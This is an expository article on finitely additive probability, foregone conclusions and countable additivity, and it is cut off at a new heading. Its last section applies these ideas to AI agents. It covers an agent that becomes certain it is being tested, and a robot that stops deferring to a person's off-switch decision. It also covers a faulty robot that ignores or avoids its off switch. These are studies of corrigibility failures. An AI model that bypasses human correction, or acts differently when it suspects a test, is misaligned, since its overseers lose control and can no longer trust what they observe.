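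Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, compare her with an agent who has imprecise probabilities. This agent knows that a coin is fair, but about an unrelated event G she can say only that its probability is between 10% and 90%. Let E be the event that the coin lands heads and G happens, or the coin lands tails and G doesn't. E has probability exactly one half. If she learns how the coin landed, her probability for E dilates, or spreads, to the whole range from 10% to 90%, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

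Suppose she judges a bet by its lowest expected value, and someone offers her a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if E happens. Before the toss, the ticket's worst-case value to her, net of its price, is 0.1. After the toss it is −0.3 whichever way the coin lands, so she would refuse the ticket. She too does better to decide before looking, and the problem arises with only two possible observations.

Seidenfeld blames the decision rule when dilation leads an agent to refuse evidence, but when non-conglomerability does so, he and his coauthors treat the refusal as a challenge to merely finitely additive beliefs. They also note that every failure of conglomerability can be turned into a violation of dominance, in which the agent prefers a bet to nothing given each X but prefers nothing to the bet overall. Pedersen and Wheeler think the two problems deserve the same treatment. They hold that the authority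 of conglomerability depends on the agent's model of uncertainty and her decision rule, which depend in turn on her beliefs, values and goals. Still, Dubins's observer has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility, so she has no unusual decision rule to change.

### Refusing the evidence

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examine three responses to this problem. In one, the agent could accept that free evidence is sometimes bad for her and avoid it. This is consistent and keeps both her prior and Bayes's rule.

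But it makes her easy to exploit. Anyone who knows the winning number can threaten to tell her and charge up to 0.5 for silence, at no risk to himself. She may also be unable to avoid the evidence, since she could overhear the number. The same problem arises in the earlier example of a counter with unknown sensitivity, where any count raises the probability that a source's strength is below 1 from 26% to 63%. If a statistician with those beliefs can take an even-money bet of 1 on a strength below 1, she should pay up to 0.47 to keep the counter switched off.

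### Giving up Bayes's rule

Dubins's observer could instead look at X without adopting her conditional probabilities as her new probabilities. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld say that Michael Goldstein's theory of belief change requires this. In his theory, a conditional probability is only today's price for a conditional bet and doesn't determine tomorrow's probability. Goldstein does require that today's probability equal today's expectation of tomorrow's, which he calls temporal coherence. The observer would violate this if she were sure to become certain of heads, so to be coherent in this sense she must expect to depart from Bayes's rule for at least some values of X.

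One way to depart from it is to ignore X and stay at one half, but a gambler who knows that she will do this can make her lose money for certain with three bets. Her probability of heads given X = 1 is one, and the probability of X = 1 is 1/4. He sells her, for 1, a ticket that pays 1 on heads, with the sale called off unless X = 1. He also sells her, for 0.125, a ticket that pays 0.5 if X = 1. She considers both prices fair. If X is not 1, he keeps the 0.125. If X is 1, he buys the first ticket back for 0.5 and pays out 0.5 on the second, which again leaves him 0.125 ahead.

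A less drastic departure costs far less. Suppose she decides in advance to use only the answer to the question "is X at most 20?". If the answer is yes, the coin must have landed heads, since each number has probability zero after tails. If the answer is no, the probability of heads is about one in a million. These two posteriors average exactly one half, as temporal coherence requires, and Good's theorem applies because there are only two possible answers. With the bet that pays 1 on heads and costs 2 on tails, waiting is now worth a good deal:

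| What she uses | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Whether X is 1 | 0.25 |
| Whether X is at most 5 | 0.484 |
| Whether X is at most 20 | 0.4999995 |
| The exact value of X | −0.5 |

She departs from Bayes's rule only when X is above 20. The geometric draw produces such a number less than one time in a million, so the gambler's guaranteed profit from a ticket that pays 1 is below 0.0000005.

*Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) answers the paradox with a geometric account of belief, and applies it to the value of paradoxical data and to finite approximation. The lottery shows why geometry might help. If the distance between two events is the probability that exactly one of them happens, then the distance between "heads" and "X is at most n" is 2^−(n+1), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Heads is therefore arbitrarily close to events that the experiment can settle. In this sense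 the experiment is almost perfectly informative, and the agent is misled only when she conditions on single numbers.

According to a review of the paper, Goldstein offers what he considers a foundational resolution, and William Sudderth's published comment, which brings in Dubins's example, is appreciative. An agent who follows the cutoff rule still faces an awkward choice. If she sees X = 37, the rule makes her almost certain of tails, while her own conditional probability makes her certain of heads. With a cutoff of 40, the rule would have agreed with Bayes's rule. Every cutoff is worse than the next one up, and having no cutoff is worst of all, so there is no best cutoff. She also has to disregard the exact number she saw, even though the ordinary ratio formula gives a definite probability of heads given that number.

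### Limiting what she may observe

The remaining option is to keep Bayes's rule and restrict the experiments, so that the agent regards a quantity as observable only if learning it can't lead her to a foregone conclusion. This looks feasible because Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that a merely finitely additive probability can be conglomerable in any finite list of partitions chosen in advance.

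The objection in the 1996 paper is that two observations can do harm together even when neither does alone. We can construct an example from the geometric distribution and the lottery. Someone tosses a fair coin and then draws two numbers, Y and Z. If the coin lands heads, both numbers come from the same source, which is equally likely to be the geometric distribution or the lottery. If it lands tails, one number comes from each source, and Y is equally likely to come from either. The draws are otherwise independent.

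Each number on its own has a one-half chance of being geometric, whichever way the coin lands, so neither reveals anything about the coin. The pair is different. Any particular pair of values has positive probability only if both numbers are geometric, which requires heads:

| Observation | Probability after heads | Probability after tails | P(heads given this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
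| Z = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Y = 1 and Z = 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

The other values follow the same pattern. An agent who learns only Y, or only Z, refuses the bet on heads and gets 0. An agent who learns both becomes certain of heads and takes the bet, so before learning either she expects to lose 0.5. Once she has seen Y for free, she should pay not to see Z, although seeing Z first would have been harmless.

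A stricter rule might require an observation to be harmless for every event, including events about the other number. That rule would exclude Y, because learning any value of Y doubles the probability of "heads and Z = 1" from 1/8 to 1/4. But the agent would have to check every event she might bet on before making an observation, even if her only question was about the coin. She also could not approve new instruments one by one, since each might be harmful in combination with data she already had.

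### Optional stopping

The term "foregone conclusion" has an older meaning in statistics. A researcher testing whether a normal mean θ is zero conventionally rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level when the sample mean is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If θ is zero, a single test rejects the hypothesis 5% of the time. If the researcher instead tests after every observation and stops at the first rejection, the chance of a false rejection rises to 19% within ten observations, 37% within 100 and 53% within 1,000, and it is 100% if there is no limit on the number of observations.

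Peter Armitage raised a related worry at a meeting whose discussion was published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He accepted that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but disagreed with Leonard Savage and others that this was an advantage of Bayesian methods. If someone deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

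If a Bayesian has a proper prior, the bound on misleading evidence limits the chance that a researcher can mislead her by choosing when to stop. Suppose she gives θ = 0 probability one half and spreads the rest over a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. If θ is zero, the chance that her probability for a nonzero mean ever reaches 95% is at most 1/19, or 5.3%, however long the researcher continues. This is because she requires stronger evidence as the sample grows. For her probability to reach 95%, the sample mean must be 3.3 standard errors from zero after 100 observations and 3.9 after 10,000.

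De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, separates several meanings of the claim that Bayesians can handle optional stopping. One is that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. Another is calibration, meaning that hypotheses given a 90% posterior probability are true 90% of the time. A third is that misleading results stay rare in a frequentist sense, as in the 5.3% bound. De Heide proves versions of all three for Bayes factors.

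In Dubins's example, the agent makes one observation, chosen in advance, so there is no selective stopping. If the coin landed tails, every value she could observe would mislead her, so no stopping rule would help. A repeated significance test, by contrast, goes wrong in a countably additive model because the researcher keeps a threshold designed for a single test. Changing the threshold fixes that problem.

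A flat prior on a normal mean seems to combine the two problems. Its 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the significance test rejects θ = 0, so a researcher who can keep sampling indefinitely is certain to get such an interval, even if θ is zero. *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking* (2026) compares the same significance test with a Bayesian analysis that uses a normal prior centred on zero. Under either prior, "θ is not zero" has probability one before any data arrive, so an interval that excludes zero doesn't raise that probability.

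The sign of θ is a more serious question. With the normal prior, if θ is negative, the chance that the posterior probability of a positive θ ever reaches 97.5% is at most 1/39, or about 2.6%. This chance is an average over negative values of θ, weighted by the prior. It approaches one for negative values very close to zero, but the prior gives those values little weight.

This calculation isn't available with a flat prior, because p has no definite value. Heath–Sudderth coherence protects the statistician instead. A finitely additive version of the flat prior satisfies the averaging identity for every bounded payoff, so the last step in Good's proof still holds and free data can't have negative value. For example, this version gives probability zero to θ being between −1 and 1, and any observation raises that probability. The new probability is 68% if the observation is 0 but practically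 zero if it is 10. It can be arbitrarily close to zero, and its average over the data she expects is zero.

Optional stopping doesn't change this, as long as the rule is certain to stop. The chance that the running mean is ever far from θ is small and the same for every θ. Truncating the flat prior to a wide range therefore matters only when θ is near an edge, which rules out strong inconsistency as before.

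The guarantee is again an average over an enormous range of parameter values, and real parameters may lie close to zero. Suppose the researcher stops at the first interval that excludes zero, or after 100 observations if none does. The final interval has its nominal 95% coverage when θ is 5, but only 63% coverage when θ is 0. *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1984) gives a similar warning about 95% intervals from an incorrect flat prior. The posterior formula does not depend on the stopping rule, but mistakes in the prior do more harm in repeated use when the data determine when to stop.

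## Whether rational belief must be countably additive

An agent whose beliefs are finitely but not countably additive may pay to avoid free evidence, and she may know in advance which way an experiment will change her beliefs. De Finetti knew of Dubins's example and still allowed such beliefs. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, quotes his view that such surprises always arise in passing from the finite to the infinite, and are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Others think these surprises prove that rational belief must be countably additive.

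### The case from fairness

De Finetti's main argument used a lottery with one ticket for each natural number. A person may give a thousand tickets equal probability, or spread probability evenly over an interval, and he saw no reason to forbid the same attitude to infinitely many tickets. Countable additivity forbids it and requires some finite set of tickets to have at least 99% of the probability. If ticket i has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), for example, the first 99 tickets have 99%, so the person should bet on them at 99 to 1 against all the others combined. De Finetti thought it strange that a purely formal axiom should require such strong opinions.

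The blog post *Against countable additivity* describes a case where the bias is even harder to accept. The centre of a universe has always produced new stars at regular intervals, and each star produces planets at regular intervals, so older stars have more planets. One planet has just exploded. It would be odd to think that it was more likely to have orbited one of the youngest N stars than one of the next N, which have more planets. But under countable additivity, the probability that it orbited one of the youngest N stars approaches one as N grows. Once that probability exceeds one half, the probability for the next N stars must be lower.

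A finitely additive probability avoids this only by giving both groups probability zero. A commenter on the post points out that no real-valued probability can make each successive group more likely than the last. Infinitesimal probabilities could, but Howson, citing Alexander Pruss, notes that they reproduce Dubins's example almost exactly, since the observer still ends up nearly certain of heads. The fair lottery is also biased, because whatever number the observer names, she is certain that the winning number is larger. Howson concludes that fairness should play no part in settling the question. A believer who has to compute her probabilities may also be unable to hold the fair lottery's distribution.

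### Flat priors and classical procedures

Finitely additive priors are also useful in statistics, because some classical procedures are optimal under a finitely additive prior but not under any proper prior. An example is the estimate x for a normal mean θ, when x has variance 1. This estimate is minimax, meaning that no other has a smaller worst-case average squared error. Its average squared error is 1 at every θ. Under a normal prior with mean zero and variance v, the best estimate is xv/(v + 1), and its average squared error is v/(v + 1), which is below 1. Under a finitely additive uniform prior, x is best. A Bayesian who allows such priors can therefore agree with much frequentist practice while still holding that a good procedure follows from some set of beliefs.

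Her opponent can explain the same procedures as limits of proper ones. At v = 9,999 the best estimate differs from x by only 0.01%, so nobody has to believe the limiting prior. The flat prior also leads to some poor procedures. With three or more means, the estimator that James and Stein published in 1961 has a smaller average total squared error than x at every parameter value. With 100 means, all zero, the average is 2 for their estimator and 100 for x. A finitely additive uniform prior does not favour either estimator, because it gives every bounded region probability zero and the advantage disappears far from the origin.

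### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), argues that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance. Suppose an agent sees an infinite sequence of binary digits one at a time. After each digit, she gives her probability that the sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. Every finite string of digits is compatible with either answer. A theorem of Joseph Doob implies that if her prior is countably additive, she is certain that her probability will converge to the truth.

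She might give probability one half to fair coin tossing and divide the other half among a list of all the periodic sequences, giving 9/10 of that half to the first, 9/100 to the second and so on. As long as the digits follow one sequence on the list, her odds that the digits are periodic eventually double with each digit. A digit that contradicts the most probable sequence not yet ruled out cuts those odds by a factor of at least five. Someone who chose the digits to confuse her could therefore keep moving her probability of periodicity above and below one half forever.

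Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some continuations would bring the probability to at least one half and others would bring it below. He shows that for every open-minded prior, the sequences that cause endless changes of mind are typical in a topological sense. This can be understood as a game in which two players take turns adding a finite block of digits. The second player can always make the agent change her mind on each turn, yet the agent gives the sequences that do this endlessly probability zero. Belot compares this with results that David Freedman proved in the 1960s for chance processes with infinitely many possible outcomes. For these processes, typical priors fail to converge on the truth for typical hypotheses, even if they give some probability to every region, although well-chosen priors always succeed.

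Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that the topological standard is self-defeating, because it would require extreme opinions about whether observed frequencies converge. The sequences in which the share of ones tends to a limit are also topologically negligible, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. They proposed instead that modesty requires people with rival opinions to respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot does not endorse conditions as strong as those Cisewski and colleagues attack. They compare his argument to de Finetti's defence of the lottery. On this reading, an agent may be confident that she will succeed, but a theory is at fault if it requires her to be.

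In his 2016 reply, Adam Elga accepts that humility should be permissible and argues that countable additivity is what rules it out. We can construct a humble agent using the infinite lottery. She wants to know whether a sequence of binary digits ends in endless zeros, and she thinks a hidden coin toss decided how the digits arise. If the coin landed heads, fair coin tosses determine every digit; if it landed tails, they determine the digits only up to a position drawn from the lottery, and the rest are zeros. However many digits she has seen, she is certain that any switch to zeros comes later. The digits she has seen are therefore equally probable given heads or tails, so her probability that the sequence ends in endless zeros stays at one half even if she sees a million zeros in a row. She knows this in advance, so she does not expect to converge on the truth.

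*Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that this use of finite additivity also supports beliefs that are worse than "modest". Suppose the example is changed so that after heads each digit is zero with probability 90%, and everything else stays the same. If the coin landed tails, the digits eventually become all zeros. The agent still thinks that the switch lies ahead, so each zero multiplies her odds of heads by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and twenty zeros multiply them by about 127,000. As the zeros continue, she becomes practically certain that the coin landed heads and that the sequence does not end in all zeros, though both beliefs are false. She becomes practically certain of the same things if the coin did land heads. This agent no longer admits that she may fail to learn, because she ends up practically certain of heads however the coin landed.

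### Infinitely many bets

The simplest argument for countable additivity is a Dutch book with infinitely many bets. An agent who gives each lottery ticket probability zero should be willing to sell, for nothing, a bet that pays 1 if that ticket wins. If she sells one on every ticket, she is certain to lose 1.

De Finetti accepted the calculation but counted only finite sets of bets. According to Howson, de Finetti's reason was that every Dutch book argument assumes that a package of fair bets is itself fair. De Finetti called this assumption rigidity, and knew that it is not strictly true of people who dislike risk. It introduces little error when the argument needs at most three small bets, as it does for the finite axioms. But he thought that extending it to infinitely many bets amounted to assuming countable additivity. Savage's theory, which derives probabilities from preferences, does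 not yield countable additivity either unless we add a continuity assumption.

Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, discusses a further difficulty that Vann McGee raised in 1999. McGee found an infinite book against an agent with ordinary, countably additive beliefs about a fair coin. Her gains depend on when tails first appears:

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Later bets | Total |
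|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The later bets follow the same pattern. Each has an expected gain of 1, so she should want them all, but if she takes them all, she is certain to lose 1. Richard Pettigrew concluded that losing to an infinite book is no sign of irrationality.

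Lopez-Wild answers with a theorem from Freedman's lecture notes. Freedman allows an infinite series of bets only if the running total stays within a fixed limit, whatever happens and however many bets have been made. Under this rule, a Dutch book exists against an agent exactly when she violates countable additivity. McGee's series breaks the rule because the agent's largest possible lead keeps growing. After ten bets, for example, she is 11,263 ahead if tails first appeared on toss 10. The lottery book satisfies the rule, since she is never more than 1 behind.

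Lopez-Wild then replaces the fixed limit with the condition that the expected value of the running total must approach the expected value of the whole series. The lottery book fails this condition because, by the agent's own probabilities, any finite number of sales has an expected loss of zero, while the whole series loses 1. A series that meets the condition can never make her lose a fixed amount for certain. The argument therefore depends on Freedman's fixed limit, to which de Finetti's objection also applies. Only countable additivity ensures that if the running totals are bounded and fair, their limit is fair too, so an agent whose probabilities lack it can accept every finite package of bets and reject the infinite one.

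Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, point out that the countable Dutch book argument may also prove too much. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 gives each point probability zero. If we allow uncountable sets of bets, an agent with this distribution will give away, for every point, a bet that pays 1 if that point is drawn, and will lose 1 for certain. Almost everyone wants to keep the uniform distribution, so a defender of the argument has to explain why we should allow countably infinite sets of bets but not uncountable ones.

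Seidenfeld and Schervish argued in 1983 that the dispute extends to de Finetti's account of belief as a kind of preference. Dubins's observer seems to violate dominance, because she refuses a bet that she would take given any value of X. She can reply that the bet loses if the coin lands tails, so taking it is not better in every final outcome. This reply depends on prizes whose value is the same in all circumstances. Seidenfeld and Schervish argued that de Finetti needed such prizes if he was to treat finitely additive beliefs as coherent and also use avoidance of a Dutch book as the standard of coherence.

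### Infinitely many forecasts

De Finetti had a second standard of coherence, based on accuracy. Under the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her probability and the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Her forecasts are incoherent if some rival set would reduce the total penalty by at least a fixed amount in every outcome. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, extend this test to infinitely many forecasts and find that it is more lenient than the betting test in the case of the lottery.

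Someone who forecasts zero for every ticket has a total penalty of 1 whichever ticket wins. A rival who forecasts 1/10 for each of the first ten tickets and zero for the rest has a penalty of 0.9 if one of those ten wins, but 1.1 if any other does. Every rival does worse than the zero forecasts for some winning tickets, because the rival's forecasts must shrink towards zero along the list or the total penalty will be infinite.

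Dubins's observer does worse. She forecasts 0.5 for heads before learning X and 1 afterwards, so her total penalty is 0.25 if the coin landed heads and 1.25 if tails. A rival who forecasts 0.75 both times has penalties of 0.125 and 1.125, beating her by 0.125 either way. Schervish and his coauthors show, under a mild condition on the scoring rules, that such a rival exists wherever conglomerability fails in a countable partition. The observer could again object to an infinite list of forecasts, but the objection is weaker here because only two of them are ever scored, the one she makes before learning X and the one for the value of X that occurs.

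### Trusting one's future beliefs

The reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984, leads to an objection that doesn't involve an infinite set of bets. Under this principle, if an agent knows what probability she will give a proposition tomorrow, and knows that she will reach it by sound reasoning from better evidence, she should adopt that probability now. Dubins's observer knows that she will be certain of heads, so she should already be certain of heads, even though the coin is fair.

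In a version of Lévy's example, no present belief satisfies Reflection. Suppose someone draws Y and Z from separate infinite lotteries on Monday and hides both numbers. On Tuesday the agent will learn Y and become certain that Z is larger. She will then take a drug that makes her forget Y, and on Wednesday she will learn Z and become certain that Y is larger. Reflection requires her to be certain of both on Monday. She could refuse to defer to her Wednesday beliefs because she will have forgotten Y, but she will still know more on Wednesday than she does on Monday.

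A supporter of the lottery therefore has to reject reflection or change how the agent updates. Howson argued in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) that finitely additive agents should not always update to their conditional probabilities. In his later paper he calls this "a strategy of despair", because conditionalisation is how Bayesians learn from experience, and he rejects the lottery instead.

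Howson's new argument starts from the logical principle that an agent who is certain of some premises should be certain of what follows from them. Finite additivity guarantees this for finitely many premises. Howson extends it to countably many with a rule he calls C-minus, under which, if each proposition on a countable list has probability one, so does the claim that they are all true. The rule excludes the lottery, where each claim of the form "ticket n does not win" has probability one, although these claims cannot all be true. It also excludes Dubins's example, where the observer is certain of each claim of the form "if X is i, the coin landed heads" without being certain of heads, which these claims together imply.

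Howson leaves open whether C-minus is weaker than countable additivity. It is weaker, and too weak to prevent foregone conclusions. Suppose that after tails the number comes from the lottery 99% of the time and from the geometric distribution the other 1%. Every combination of coin result and number then has positive probability, so only a proposition true in every possible case has probability one, and C-minus is satisfied. But whatever value X takes, the probability of heads rises from 50% to 1/1.01, or about 99%. C-minus prevents the observer from becoming wrongly certain, but she can still know in advance that she will become very confident of heads.

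### Easwaran's comparative principle

Kenny Easwaran proposed a principle in 2013 that requires countable additivity and nothing stronger. Under this principle, a probability P is unacceptable if another probability Q gives every cell of some partition a higher probability than P does. This can't happen in a finite partition, since both sets of probabilities add up to one. It does happen in the lottery, because a distribution that gives ticket i probability 2^−i gives every ticket a higher probability than the fair lottery does. It can't happen in an uncountable partition, because no real-valued probability can give every cell a positive value. The uniform distribution on an interval therefore satisfies the principle, and Easwaran concludes that it isn't arbitrary to require countable additivity and nothing stronger.

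Stewart and Nielsen relate the principle to learning. If every possible observation raises the probability of heads, Bayes's formula implies that every observation is more probable given heads than unconditionally. In Dubins's example, X = i has probability 2^−i given heads and half that unconditionally. The distribution given heads is therefore a Q of the kind Easwaran forbids.

The principle is stricter than conglomerability because it forbids a rise in probability even when the rise has no fixed minimum. In Stewart and Nielsen's example, one of two equally probable lotteries, a and b, produces a number n. The probability that it was lottery a is then 1/2 + 2^−n, which is 100% for n = 1, 75% for n = 2 and 62.5% for n = 3. Every number therefore raises the probability of a above one half, but the rise shrinks towards zero as n grows. Stewart and Nielsen prove that every event in the example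 satisfies conglomerability. However, the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only about 0.63, and each number n has a probability below 2^−n, the value it would have under a distribution that adds up to 1.

Stewart and Nielsen prove that, within a single partition, the comparative principle is equivalent to disintegrability, provided that the averages are ordinary countable sums and not the looser averages that Dubins allowed. The difference matters for the lottery on its own. If an observer learns exactly which ticket won, every event about the winning number becomes certain or impossible, and her conditional probabilities average correctly in Dubins's sense. Nothing goes wrong with her learning, but her beliefs still violate the comparative principle because the tickets' probabilities do not add up to one. Anyone who accepts the lottery has already accepted that, and Stewart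 and Nielsen doubt that the principle will persuade people who accept failures of conglomerability.

### Which partitions should count

The strongest objection to merely finitely additive beliefs is that they fail conglomerability, but countably additive beliefs can fail it too. Under de Finetti and Dubins's account of conditional probability, even a uniform distribution on an interval fails it in some uncountable partition. Requiring conglomerability in every partition would therefore rule out continuous distributions along with the lottery. Critics of countable additivity infer that conglomerability is reasonable to require only in finite partitions.

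One way to resist this is to adopt Kolmogorov's account, under which countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in general. Stewart and Nielsen describe the choice as a trade-off. Kolmogorov's account leads to the Borel paradox, and the conditional probabilities it requires sometimes do not exist. Some that do exist are improper, meaning that an event can have probability below one given itself.

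Another way is to require conglomerability only for what an agent could observe. An instrument reports a quantity to a limited number of digits, so an experiment has at most countably many possible results. Howson uses this point to explain why his rule about certainty should cover countable lists of propositions but not uncountable ones. The same point would also excuse countably additive beliefs that fail to be conglomerable in uncountable partitions, since nobody could ever learn which cell is true.

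But this restriction also excludes many contrived countable partitions, which removes part of the case for countable additivity. An agent who knew which few experiments she would ever face could satisfy the restricted requirement with merely finitely additive beliefs. Defenders of countable additivity therefore have to claim that she should be prepared for every countable experiment anyone might devise. That claim is plausible for an agent who cannot foresee what she will learn.

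## Whether an artificial agent with such beliefs can be trusted about its reward and deployment

Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on the system being unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let people correct it. The system could lose that reason if its prior made every possible observation raise its confidence about what people want.

There seems to be no published study of an agent with a merely finitely additive or strongly inconsistent prior over whether it is deployed or what its designers want. The closest work uses improper priors on rewards for other purposes. The examples below therefore show only what would happen if an agent had such beliefs.

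### Mistaking deployment for a test

Suppose an agent gives probability one half to the hypothesis E that its current work is a test. At the start of each episode it sees the episode's number, X. Test runs are usually short, so if E is true, X has a geometric distribution. If the agent is deployed, X could be any whole number, and the agent treats them all as equally likely. This is Dubins's example with new labels, so whatever number the agent sees, it becomes permanently certain that it is in a test.

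The direction of the error depends on which hypothesis spreads probability more thinly over the possible numbers. If the agent expected low numbers in deployment and had no idea how long tests might run, it would become certain that it was deployed, whatever number it saw.

The harm depends on how the agent acts on its belief. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it expects actions in a simulation to have no consequences. An agent that is always certain it is being tested would hold that belief in deployment too, so its behaviour in tests would at least be a fair guide to its behaviour in deployment. But if it takes risks only when it believes they are harmless, it would also take them in deployment.

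### Feedback that always has the same effect

The example of the counter with unknown sensitivity also applies to feedback about rewards. Suppose a household robot doesn't know how much harm, θ, its cleaning does each day, and gives θ a gamma(2,1) prior, with mean 2. Its owner makes Y complaints a day, where Y is Poisson with mean λθ and λ measures how readily the owner complains. The robot knows nothing about λ and gives it a flat prior on the positive numbers.

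As before, the formal posterior for θ is gamma(1,1) whatever the number of complaints. If the cleaning has a benefit of 1.5 a day, then before the robot hears from the owner it should stop, because the expected harm is 2. Once it has heard from the owner, the expected harm is 1 whether there were no complaints or 300, so it should carry on.

More days of feedback from the same owner don't help. If the owner makes s complaints in n days, averaging over λ again multiplies the prior by 1/θ, so the posterior is still gamma(1,1). A proper prior on λ, such as an exponential distribution with mean 1, lets the robot learn:

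| Complaints in one day | Expected harm, flat prior on λ | Expected harm, exponential prior on λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.6 |

With the exponential prior, the robot carries on only if the owner doesn't complain.

Feedback can also be uninformative for a reason unrelated to improper priors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that for any reward function and any behaviour, some way of planning produces that behaviour from that reward function. If an AI system does not know how a person's choices follow from her preferences, her behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, so the system has no reason to change its belief about the reward. The robot with the flat prior does worse, because its belief always shifts toward less harm.

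### Improper priors on rewards in existing research

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an expert's actions to infer what the expert is trying to achieve. It suggests a uniform prior on the reward of each state, between fixed limits. For users who don't want to set limits, it suggests trying a flat improper prior on all reward functions.

In Ramachandran and Amir's model, a flat prior over unbounded rewards doesn't give a proper posterior. Adding the same amount to the reward of every state changes no comparison between actions, so observed choices provide no evidence against such a change. The prior gives these changes infinite total weight, and the data never reduce it. The sampling method needs only ratios of posterior densities, so a program could produce samples without any sign that the posterior's total weight was infinite. Their proof that the method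 converges quickly covers only a uniform prior over bounded rewards.

Improper priors can also work well for an agent that learns from rewards. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option's rewards are normally distributed with unknown mean and standard deviation σ. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a possible mean for each option from its posterior and chooses the option with the highest draw. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. Under any reasonable rule, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

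Honda and Takemura prove that a flat prior on the mean and σ reaches this lower limit, but that a prior proportional to 1/σ does not always reach it. With the Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/σ², regret can grow as a power of the number of rounds. Ranking the flat and 1/σ priors by coverage gives the opposite order. The 1/σ prior gives intervals for a mean with exactly the right coverage. After three observations, the flat prior's 95% interval has 99.7% coverage for every mean and σ, a strong inconsistency in the cautious direction.

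Caution helps here because the best option may, by chance, give a few low rewards close together. If the posterior is too narrow, the agent will hardly ever try that option again. This happens rarely, but the loss is so large that it accounts for most of the average loss. In simulations with six options, *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* (2023) found that a modified sampling rule greatly improved the results of the 1/σ prior. The best prior for an agent therefore depends on the decisions it makes as well as on coverage.

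### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an act with unknown value U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the act or switches the robot off. If she allows the act exactly when U is positive, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

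Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }.

Suppose the act is worth either +1 or −1:

| Probability that the act is worth +1 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At 99% confidence, the robot would act without asking if the delay itself reduced utility by more than 0.01. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.99 − e, so the robot also prefers to act at once when e is above 1%. At 50% confidence, it would wait for any person who did better than chance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should be overruled, and give the example of an autonomous car carrying an unaccompanied toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary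 beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result with the theorem that free information never has negative value. That theorem can fail for an agent whose beliefs are merely finitely additive, but it holds here because the person has only two possible responses. The danger comes instead from what the robot learns before it decides whether to wait.

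Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the act is good and then reads a number from the same sources as in the example that showed Howson's rule to be too weak. An act worth +1 replaces heads, and an act worth −1 replaces tails. Every possible number raises the robot's probability that the act is good to about 99%, so its gain from waiting falls from 0.50 to 0.01. If the person decides wrongly 5% of the time, the robot will now always bypass her. The act is harmful in half of all cases, so acting at once is worth 0 on average, whereas waiting would have been worth 0.45.

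A proper prior does not guarantee that a robot will accept correction either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a risky act is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and a safe act is worth 1 to everyone. The robot has the right prior over the two kinds of people, but in 10% of cases a programming error reverses a sign in its reward function, so that it values the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky act whatever the person says. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so her expected value is negative whatever instructions she gives.

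Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to. If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can secure an average of 0.9, but a faulty robot may still avoid situations where she can use the switch. Carey notes that an erroneous prior could cause the same problems as the sign error.

### Whether a machine can hold such a prior

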